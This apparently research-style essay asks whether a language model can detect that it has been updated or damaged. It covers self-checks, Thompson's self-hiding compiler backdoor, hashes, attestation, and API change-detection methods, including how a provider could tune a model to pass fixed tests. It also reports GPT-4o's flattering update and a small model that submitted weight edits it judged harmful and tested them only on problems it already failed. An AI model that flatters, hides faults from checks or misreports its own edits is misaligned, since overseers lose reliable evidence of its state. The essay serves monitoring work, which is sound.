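In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) uses an imagined drug trial to ask what a reasoner should conclude on learning that something may have damaged its reasoning. The drug affects 80% of people. They get simple logic puzzles wrong almost every time, but they feel normal, and videos show them defending absurd answers with complete confidence. In a practice question before the trial starts, a volunteer is told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and he correctly concludes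 that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that the drug was in the coffee he has just drunk.

Christensen thinks the volunteer should become much less confident in his answer, even if he happens to be immune and reasoned flawlessly. He would be rash to bet heavily on it. If the question were about a drug dose for a critically ill patient, he should ask someone else to check his answer.

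The volunteer cannot show that he is immune by arguing, "My answer follows from the facts of the puzzle, so it is right. The drug makes susceptible people get it wrong. So I must be immune." Every step is true if he is immune, but the people in the videos argue exactly this way, and if 100 volunteers did so, about 80 would be mistaken. Christensen notes that the reasoning is not circular in the usual sense, since no premise mentions immunity. Christensen's explanation is that the volunteer has to "bracket" his reasons, at least in part, which means setting aside a proof he may have understood perfectly. A friend who hasn't drunk the coffee can rely fully on the same proof.

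Philosophers disagree about how far the volunteer's confidence should fall. Christensen has met people who think it should fall to no more than 20%, others who think it shouldn't fall at all, and some in between. *Higher‐Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat* (2014) identifies a puzzle in some such cases, where the correct rules seem to require a person both to believe a claim and to suspend judgement about it.

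The volunteer's confidence might be reasonable again if he could be certain that he had judged the question the same way before he drank the coffee. Christensen removes that certainty by supposing that the drug also distorts people's memories of how confident they used to be. The volunteer can then no longer rely on his own memories, even if the drug has left them untouched, much as the Shangri-La traveller could not rely on hers.

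A deployed model usually gets no warning that it may have been damaged. Suppose, though, that the developer tells it that it has just been updated and that one in ten such updates does harm. On Christensen's account, the model should say that the chance of damage is about 10%, and finding nothing wrong when it checks itself should hardly change that figure. This answer is sensible, but it only repeats what the developer said.

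### Believing oneself systematically wrong

A model could also report that its judgement *is* damaged. The damage might make its judgement unreliable or anti-reliable. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) describe an unreliable faculty as one that does not track the truth very well, and an anti-reliable faculty as one that tends to get things wrong. They argue that anti-reliability calls for an extremely different response.

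Christensen repeats one of their examples, a man who is reliably wrong about which way to turn when navigation is difficult. Turning the other way doesn't help, because his final decisions are wrong even after he has tried to correct for the fault. They advise him to suspend belief about the direction, since he then has no mistaken opinions about it to worry about.

Egan and Elga also prove limits on how mistaken people can reasonably think they are about a subject. A simple limit of this kind applies to someone who believes a claim only when she thinks it more likely true than false, and who knows which claims she believes. The share of her beliefs that she expects to be true is the average of the probabilities she gives them, so it must be over one half. If she came to think that most of them were false, she would have to give some of them up.

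Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that people can be rational to think themselves systematically wrong. In a similar example from Christensen, a psychologist tells a man that he underestimates people with certain accents, that his attempts to compensate will fail, and that he cannot stop forming such opinions. Believing that he is systematically wrong may then be the man's most reasonable option, even though it conflicts with the opinions he keeps forming.

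These results concern what a rational thinker can consistently believe, but a language model's output need not be consistent. A model can write "my estimates of risk are usually wrong" and supply another estimate in the next line. The developer need not resolve the conflict, because the judgement in doubt is the model's and not her own. If she knows that a model gets 80% of certain yes-or-no questions wrong, she can reverse its answers and be right 80% of the time. The model could not do the same if the fault also affected its corrections. She can also treat the statement "my judgement is damaged" as evidence, whose strength depends on how often sound and damaged models each produce it. With the invented figures above, the statement would raise the chance of a change from 10% to 18%.

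### The compiler that hid its own flaw

Programmers know a version of this problem from a lecture by Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into binary code, which a machine can run. The C compiler is itself written in C, so an existing compiler has to translate each new version.

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, starts with a harmless example. To make a compiler recognize a new symbol, `\v`, for the character with code number 11, a programmer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source code once and compiles it. After that, the source can define `\v` as `\v`. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler gets it from the compiler used to build it.

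The attack he describes uses the same trick:

1. He alters the compiler so that, whenever it translates Unix's login program, it adds a second password that he knows. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this.
2. He adds another alteration, which recognises the source of the compiler itself and puts both alterations into the translation.
3. He compiles this version, installs the binary, and deletes both alterations from the source.

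The source is now clean, but every compiler built from it contains both alterations, and so does every login program. Thompson concludes that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" will protect the user. He adds that he could have used a lower-level program, or even hardware microcode, where such a flaw would be harder still to find.

The source code in this story is like the written instructions a developer gives a model. Suppose she asks an altered model to read its instructions and confirm that it follows them. Even if the instructions are faultless, the altered weights determine how the model interprets them, just as the altered compiler determines what the clean source code becomes.

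The parallel is limited because Thompson designed his flaw to survive inspection, while most faults in training are accidents with no particular tendency to escape a self-check. But a developer who keeps retraining a model until it passes its self-check can unintentionally select for faults that escape it, because she removes the faults it can detect and leaves any it misses.

### Damage that spares the checker

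The four-step argument shows only that *some* damage leaves the verdict unchanged. A defender of self-checks can fairly reply that a lot of other damage might change it. People with failing memories often notice the failure because they can still reason about missed appointments. A network could likewise lose one ability and keep what it needs to detect the loss, as Gemma could still detect injected concepts after losing its refusal direction.

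An example in Elga's *Lucky to be rational* (2008) shows what this reply has to assume. Lack of oxygen (hypoxia) can impair a pilot's reasoning while she feels confident and relaxed. Elga's pilot has calculated that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, and she should become much less sure of her calculation. In a footnote, Elga assumes for simplicity that hypoxia does not affect the pilot's reasoning about this risk. Without that assumption, she might look at the altitude, remember everything she knows about hypoxia, and still decide that she is obviously fine.

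The reply is correct but incomplete. For example, the 10% risk could be split equally between two kinds of damage. The self-check usually catches the first kind, so only 20% of models with it report "unchanged". It misses the second kind completely, so 95% of models with that damage report "unchanged", the same rate as among sound models. After a verdict of "unchanged", the chance of the first kind falls from 5% to 1.1%, while the chance of the second rises slightly, from 5% to 5.2%, because the first kind has become less likely. The total risk falls from 10% to 6.3%, but more than four fifths of the remaining risk is from damage that the self-check cannot detect.

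So the objection still limits the argument, and it is a good reason to run self-checks, which take few resources. But it doesn't give a model a way to tell which kind of damage it might have. To find out what a self-check catches, a developer would have to test it from outside, by deliberately damaging copies of the model and counting how many detect the damage.

### Knowing without proving that one knows

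Another objection is that the argument asks for too much. According to reliabilism, a family of theories in philosophy, a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can prove that the process is reliable. A small child who sees a dog knows that there is a dog, even though she has no opinion about whether eyesight is reliable. On this view, a sound model with a reliable self-check knows that it is sound, in whatever sense models know things.

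A reliabilist would say that insisting on proof assumes the KK thesis, that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Reliabilists have good reason to reject this thesis. A person with a reliable way of detecting dogs can know that there is a dog, even if they lack the reliable way of detecting their own knowledge that they would need to know that they know it. Alston goes further and argues that epistemic circularity doesn't prevent people from knowing that they know something. In his view, a person with reliable senses could use them to learn that her senses are reliable, and could be justified in believing that she had done so.

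The objection may well be correct as an account of knowledge, and nothing in the four steps refutes it. But it doesn't help the developer, because it applies only if the model's judgement is in fact reliable. A sound model and a damaged one can both output "I know that my judgement is intact". On the reliabilist view, that sentence is true only of the sound model, and the developer still has to find out which one she has.

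Whether a self-check is reliable also depends on what "reliable" means. Alston defines a reliable source as one that tends to produce true beliefs in the situations where it normally works. By that standard, even the model imagined earlier that always denies having changed would be reliable, because nine in ten of its denials are true, although it detects nothing. The self-check in the first example is right less often, in only 86.5% of cases. Some theories of knowledge, such as Robert Nozick's, add the stricter condition that the believer would not have held the belief if it had been false. A sound model's belief that it is sound fails that condition whenever the damage in question would have left its verdict the same.

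### Why people still trust their own judgement

If language models cannot certify their own reliability, neither can people, because nobody can confirm that their reasoning works without relying on it. Alston's result about full reflective justification applies to every human belief, yet hardly anyone takes it as a reason to stop trusting themselves. It would therefore be unfair to require self-certification of language models.

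The comparison rightly shows that the problem isn't unique to language models, but it doesn't show that a model's verdict after an update deserves the trust that people ordinarily place in themselves. Elga distinguishes two reasons for self-doubt. One is the general worry that one's beliefs might all hang together and still be unjustified, which applies to everybody all the time and to which he offers no solution. The other is evidence that something has put one's reasoning at risk, which should lower one's confidence. The pilot's altitude is evidence of this second kind, and so is a nurse's remark, in another of Christensen's examples, that the doctor who has just made a diagnosis has been awake for 36 hours. An update known to do harm one time in ten also puts reasoning at risk, so a model shouldn't rely on its own verdict afterwards, just as the pilot and the doctor shouldn't rely on feeling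 fine.

People also usually have more evidence about whether they have changed. The pilot learns of the danger from her altitude, which does not depend on how clearly she is thinking. Longtime friends can tell someone that she has changed. And a person's whole brain is rarely altered overnight, whereas an update can adjust all of a model's weights at once.

Elga describes another kind of influence that fits fine-tuning rather well. A scholar tosses a coin to choose between Harvard and Oxford, and the choice determines his view on a disputed philosophical question. In one version, his university made him apply his own standards carelessly, by trusting the local experts too much, and he should become less confident when he finds out. In another, the university changed his standards, and he applies the new ones perfectly. Elga thinks he may then keep his view, because he has no special reason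 to believe he is violating his own standards.

An update could likewise change a model's idea of an acceptable risk. The model would check its decisions against its new standards and find no mistake, and its confidence might be reasonable. But the developer wanted to know whether the model still meets her standards, and it can't establish that by checking itself against the new ones.

### The outside test needs trust too

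The last objection is that the same argument applies to outside tests, so preferring them may seem only to move the problem. Somebody has to write an outside test, run it and read the results, and each of these steps could go wrong. In a real case, researchers would have to estimate figures like the example's 95% and 20%, using methods that someone else could question. Alston's camera needs an observer, and Thompson's suspicion extends to the hardware.

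The objection is correct that outside tests give no certainty, but the calculation only requires a test whose result would probably be different if the model had changed. An update to the model doesn't usually damage the tester's judgement too, so even if that judgement is faulty, the two are unlikely to fail together for the same reason. That advantage disappears if the test is less independent than it looks. A developer who has the updated model grade its own answers, or uses a grader built from the same faulty checkpoint, may just be repeating the self-check.

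An annotated edition of Thompson's lecture includes a note on a countermeasure, from a PhD dissertation, that relies on independence in this way. Diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler written by somebody else. The second compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting program then compiles that same source again. If the suspect compiler has no hidden alteration, and a few technical conditions hold, the final file should match the suspect compiler's binary bit for bit. A hidden alteration would show up as a difference. The second compiler may have bugs and an unknown author, as long as it does not contain the same hidden alteration.

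## What evidence from outside the model can establish

Diverse double-compiling ends with a bit-for-bit comparison of two files. A developer can check whether a model's weights have changed in a similar way, and needs to keep only the old file's cryptographic hash, a checksum designed so that changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated result. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so if today's weights have the same hash as last month's, the developer can treat the two files as identical. This is much stronger evidence than anything the model could say about itself.

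A matching hash shows that a file is the same, but not that the servers have loaded it, and it doesn't cover the system prompt, the safety filters or the serving software. A mismatch is even less informative, because rounding one weight changes the hash as thoroughly as replacing the whole model. Hashes also show little about a model's history. If a company fine-tuned a model for a week and then restored the old file, the hash would match again, and only a hash recorded during that week would show the change.

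### What a model's name refers to

Users usually can't hash a model's weights, because the weights are on the provider's servers. They have only a name, such as GPT-4o. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) defines such a name as a stable reference over a set of circumstances, such as different times, users and regions, if the same configuration answers requests in all of them. The configuration is everything that produces the answer, including weights, prompts, filters, software and hardware. A product name is stable only as long as the company keeps it so, whereas a hash is stable because the contents of the file determine it.

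Companies often update a model without changing its name. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat in its API for nineteen months, through ten documented releases of the underlying model (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026). DeepSeek announced those releases, but *Silent Updates* is more concerned with updates that noticeably affect what users get and are not publicly disclosed. The paper examines the documentation of nine companies that offer their own models through an API, to see whether an outsider could connect a published safety evaluation to the system now answering requests.

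All nine companies gave their models dated or versioned names, and seven published safety results with figures, but outsiders couldn't confirm that any of the companies was serving the system it had evaluated. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, covers "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking" but doesn't specify which API snapshot, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", produced its results. Anthropic came closest, because it named a fixed version and stated that it had evaluated the final release of Claude Opus 4.7. Even then, outsiders have only the provider's word that the model named in an API reply is the one that produced it. One researcher did the scoring and a co-author audited the evidence. The result shows what outsiders can check, not that any company served something other than what it had tested.

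Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, already uses better labels. It identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. This guards well against someone switching versions by accident. But the user gets the hash from Replicate and still has to trust the company to run the version it names, so Abraham and Bucknall slightly overstate the case when they conclude that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served version is identical.

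OpenAI has offered a more detailed label, a code called system_fingerprint that comes with replies and is supposed to identify the configuration that produced them. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names, 11,600 times each. A dated snapshot of GPT-4o returned the fewest different codes, 37, while the undated GPT-4.1 returned 223. No single code accounted for more than 18.8% of the replies under any name.

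The codes give some information about which snapshot is running. OpenAI's documentation says the undated GPT-4o name pointed to the August 2024 snapshot. Of the 137 codes returned under the undated name, 121 also appeared under that snapshot, and none appeared under the other two. But the codes change so often without any announced change to the model that a new code is very weak evidence of new weights. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated.

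### Attesting the running system

Attestation is meant to close the gap between the file and the reply. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware designed to keep even the machine's operator from interfering with what runs there. The scheme that Ristea and Mavroudis describe works roughly like this:

1. When the system starts, the provider commits to particular weights and a particular serving configuration.
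2. The hardware issues a report that ties a signing key to that configuration.
3. The system signs its replies with the key.
4. An auditor checks the signature and compares the report with an earlier one.

If the provider changes anything the report covers, the report changes too. A user with signed replies from September and October could therefore check whether the same configuration produced both, without anyone having to reveal the weights.

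The provider still has to set up the environment honestly, and the scheme fails if the provider controls the whole attestation infrastructure. (This is Thompson's worry about microcode again.) A valid report also contains no information about the model's quality, so a flattering model can have one. If the report changes, somebody still has to find out whether the model's behaviour changed too.

The main obstacle to attestation is practical. It needs the provider's cooperation, suitable hardware and a system for managing keys, which Ristea and Mavroudis say does not yet exist for AI services. A cryptographic proof can also show that a given model produced a given reply, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) say in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that one such proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights.

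### Repeating the same questions

Without the provider's help, an outsider can only send requests and study the replies. The obvious method is to repeat a fixed set of prompts and compare the replies with a fixed baseline. A difference too large to be due to chance shows that the system now behaves differently on those prompts. A hash cannot show this change in behavior, which may be exactly what the user wants to know about.

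Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one, because the change may affect prompts that nobody sent. A provider that recognised the test could also tune a new model to answer it like the old one. Contracts can also restrict testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that prohibit benchmarking or could be read that way.

Frequent testing is also expensive. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that asking GPT-4.1 a set of 100 algebra questions every hour would cost $332 a year, while their own method would cost 14 cents.

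### Tracking output probabilities

Their method uses the probabilities that a network computes before the software picks a token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few. The researchers tested endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, where an endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Of the endpoints they could reach, 23% returned log probabilities. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and record the log probabilities.

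These numbers fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, partly because a server processes each request together with others. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages from two periods:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens that appeared, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second periods. To test whether S is larger than expected by chance, they shuffle the responses between the two periods many times and count how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large.

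The method could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning in altered copies of five small open models. Adapters were harder to detect. In the smallest model, one training step with an adapter moved the weights about 1/3,000 as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

The researchers then queried 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They had no independent record to confirm these changes, but they used a strict threshold, requiring S to be above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. When the researchers asked about some earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

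Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, where users might expect more stability because the original weights are public. The sample contained more open-weight models, but their rate of suspected changes was also higher. Microsoft's Azure and xAI had the other three changes, and OpenAI had none. Tracking time across all endpoints at these three companies totaled 11.3 years, so they had about one suspected change every four years. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, or about one a year. Hosts of open models can quantize them or replace the serving software, so the higher rate doesn't show that anyone retrained them.

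The method can't distinguish between these causes. In one case at the host Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change to the software that converts between text and tokens. The method also compared each day with the next, so it would probably have missed a habit that grew slowly.

### Prompts that are almost a tie

Most endpoints return no probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get around this with "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens are practically tied. If the first token's score is d higher than the second's, and no other token is close, the software picks the first with probability

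1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)),

where T is the sampling temperature. Suppose an update moves d from 0 to 0.01. At T = 1, the probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and it would take more than 100,000 samples to notice. At T = 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%. The endpoint used to alternate between two words and now always gives the same one, so a few samples are enough. On an ordinary prompt, where one token is well ahead, a low temperature has the opposite effect and hides small changes completely.

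Exact ties should be extremely rare, but rounding and server fluctuations make them common in practice. The study found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints, and its method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the replies.

They also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The test did not show what had changed, but Together AI's public changelog explains one case. On 29 January the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

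### Two changes that users noticed

In April 2025, ChatGPT users remembered earlier conversations and could tell from the tone of new replies that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that OpenAI later blamed a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and reversed it within four days. The name GPT-4o stayed the same, so researchers who had evaluated the model a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

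The infrastructure faults that Anthropic disclosed in September 2025 were harder to spot. They made some of Claude's replies worse. Chauvin and colleagues note that the faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. According to Anthropic's postmortem, user complaints prompted the investigation, and the company's evaluations had not captured the decline.

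A fault that affects only some requests is easy to miss. If the system had assigned requests to servers at random, one test request at the peak would have had an 84% chance of avoiding the fault, and ten would have had a 17% chance of all avoiding it (0.84¹⁰). Claude could also have truthfully answered that its weights had not changed, but this would not have helped a user who was getting worse replies.

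The table shows what each check would probably have found. These are inferences from how the checks work, not results.

| Check | GPT-4o's training update | Claude's infrastructure faults |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | A mismatch, with no hint that the model flatters | Probably a match |
| Attestation | A different report | A different report only if the fault altered something the report covers |
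| Fixed behavioural tests | A change, if the prompts gave the model an opportunity to flatter | A decline, if enough requests met the fault |
| Output probabilities | Very probably a change, of unknown kind | A change in the affected replies, if the fault reached the first token |
| Asking the model | At best, that it flatters now | Very little, unless the fault was visible in the chat |

### A model with access to the weights

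A model can also do some of this checking if someone gives it the tools. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) describes the experiment that the Rio Times reported, in which Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, edited itself and got better at maths. In another part of the work, the same model had to repair a damaged copy of itself.

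The researchers had overwritten eight rows of one matrix, in layer 30 of 64, with random numbers 200 times as widely spread as the matrix's normal entries. The damaged copy solved none of 200 test problems. Qwen could read the copy's weights in a Python session and run the copy up to 20 times, but it could not access the original weights through the session.

Qwen first found that the damaged copy's activations grew sharply from layer to layer. It identified the early layers as the likely source and tried several edits, which didn't help. Then, for most of the matrices that write a layer's output, it divided the largest weight by the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162.3 in the others. After Qwen limited the extreme values in the damaged matrix, the copy's accuracy rose from 0% to 33.0%. The undamaged model's accuracy was 58.5%.

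The diagnosis was only partly right. Qwen treated the damage as widespread, so it also limited the extreme values in 19 healthy matrices. When Fan and colleagues applied only Qwen's change to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55.0% of the problems. The unnecessary edits had lowered the score by 22 percentage points, and Qwen never detected this loss.

The experiment shows how much a model can find out when it can read weights as numbers. The model ran on undamaged weights while it examined a damaged copy, so this was not a self-check. Fan and colleagues chose this setup so that the damage would not affect the model's reasoning. The damaged copy could hardly have examined itself, since most of its replies were broken text. They also told Qwen that some values in the copy were corrupted, though not which ones, so it didn't have to detect that something was wrong.

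The damage was also extreme enough to find without a baseline. When the researchers tried noise 20 or 60 times the normal spread, accuracy on a set of easy problems hardly changed, so they used the strongest setting. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly and would probably leave no such outlier, so a model would normally need the earlier file, or at least its hash, to detect it. The repair didn't restore the original file, since none of the 139,264 weights in the damaged rows returned to its original value.

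A smaller version of the model, with 9 billion weights and the same tools, did much worse. While examining a damaged copy of itself, it printed a measure of spread for a series of matrices. The damaged matrix had about eight times the spread of any other, but the model did not remark on this or recognise it as a sign of the damage.

In a separate session, this model edited its own weights. It tested the edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not detect a loss of accuracy. It concluded that its changes had "made things worse or had no effect" and submitted them anyway. Its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5% to zero.

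Each model size had only one repair session, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably the large model would succeed. A deployed model with these tools would also depend on whoever ran the Python session to give it the file the servers were using.

### What a log or a prompt is worth

In an ordinary chat, evidence from outside checks reaches a model only as text. The operator may put a version number in the system prompt, a search may turn up a changelog, or the user may mention an announcement. The model should treat such text as testimony and consider how likely it would be to appear if it were false.

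A log entry is usually stronger evidence of a change than the absence of an entry is of no change. Suppose, for illustration, that a change happens in half of all months, that the provider logs 70% of these changes, and that a mistaken entry appears in 1% of the months without a change. An entry then raises the chance of a change from 50% to 98.6% (0.35/0.355), while the absence of an entry lowers it only to 23% (0.15/0.645). Abraham and Bucknall found that changelogs cover new models and prices more consistently than changes in the behaviour of existing models. A model should therefore be especially careful about treating the absence of an entry as evidence that its behaviour is the same.

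A line in the system prompt such as "You have not been updated since June" is weak evidence that the model hasn't changed, because the line would still be there after an update unless somebody remembered to delete it. "This version went live on 14 September" is more useful, since the user can check it. Neither line necessarily covers changes to the prompt itself, the filters or the servers. Including a hash of the weights in the prompt adds little on its own, because the model can't check it against the weights it is running on.

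The change may also be in the prompt. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts for Grok reached users of X. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Grok could not have told from the text alone that an instruction was unauthorised. A model should therefore say when information comes from its prompt ("my instructions give this date") and not present it as something it has observed. This applies even more to a user's remark that the model was retrained last night, since ChatGPT readily apologised for advice it had never given.

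If a credible log records an update, the model should accept the log even if it detects nothing unusual, because an altered model would often detect nothing either. But an empty log isn't a reason to dismiss a user's evidence of a change. During Anthropic's faults, a user's saved replies might have been better evidence of a decline than the release notes.

### An answer to the user's question

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant, "Have you changed since last month?" Its system prompt gives its name and today's date, and it has no changelog, stored notes or search tool. A good answer would be:

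> I can't tell whether I've changed. My instructions give my name and today's date, but they don't mention any updates. From what I know about systems like me, I infer that our conversation isn't changing my weights. The company may have changed the model, its instructions or the software since last month, even if the name is the same. I can't check, because I have no access to my weights or to last month's conversations. I haven't noticed a change, but I probably wouldn't notice one. The company's release notes are a good place to start. If you've saved any replies from last month, you could run the same prompts several times each in new chats and compare the new replies with the old ones.

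New chats keep the current conversation from influencing the replies, and repetition matters because a model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. If the question is whether this model's judgement has got worse, the user or another model should compare the replies.

The model could be more definite if it knew more about the product. In the four-month tracking study, endpoints averaged 0.86 suspected changes per year. If those changes were spread evenly, an endpoint would have about a 7% chance of a suspected change in any month. A model that knew it was Composer, which Cursor updates frequently, could say that its weights had almost certainly changed.

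If the system prompt included a release note dated 20 September, the model should start its answer by citing it: "According to the release note in my instructions, the company updated me on 20 September." The model could then repeat the note's description of the update, but it should not add that it has felt sharper or more helpful since then.

A model would have no grounds for saying "No, I'm the same as ever," so this would be a poor answer even if it happened to be true. But it would be too cautious to say "I can't know anything about myself," since the model has access to its instructions and some information about how language models work.
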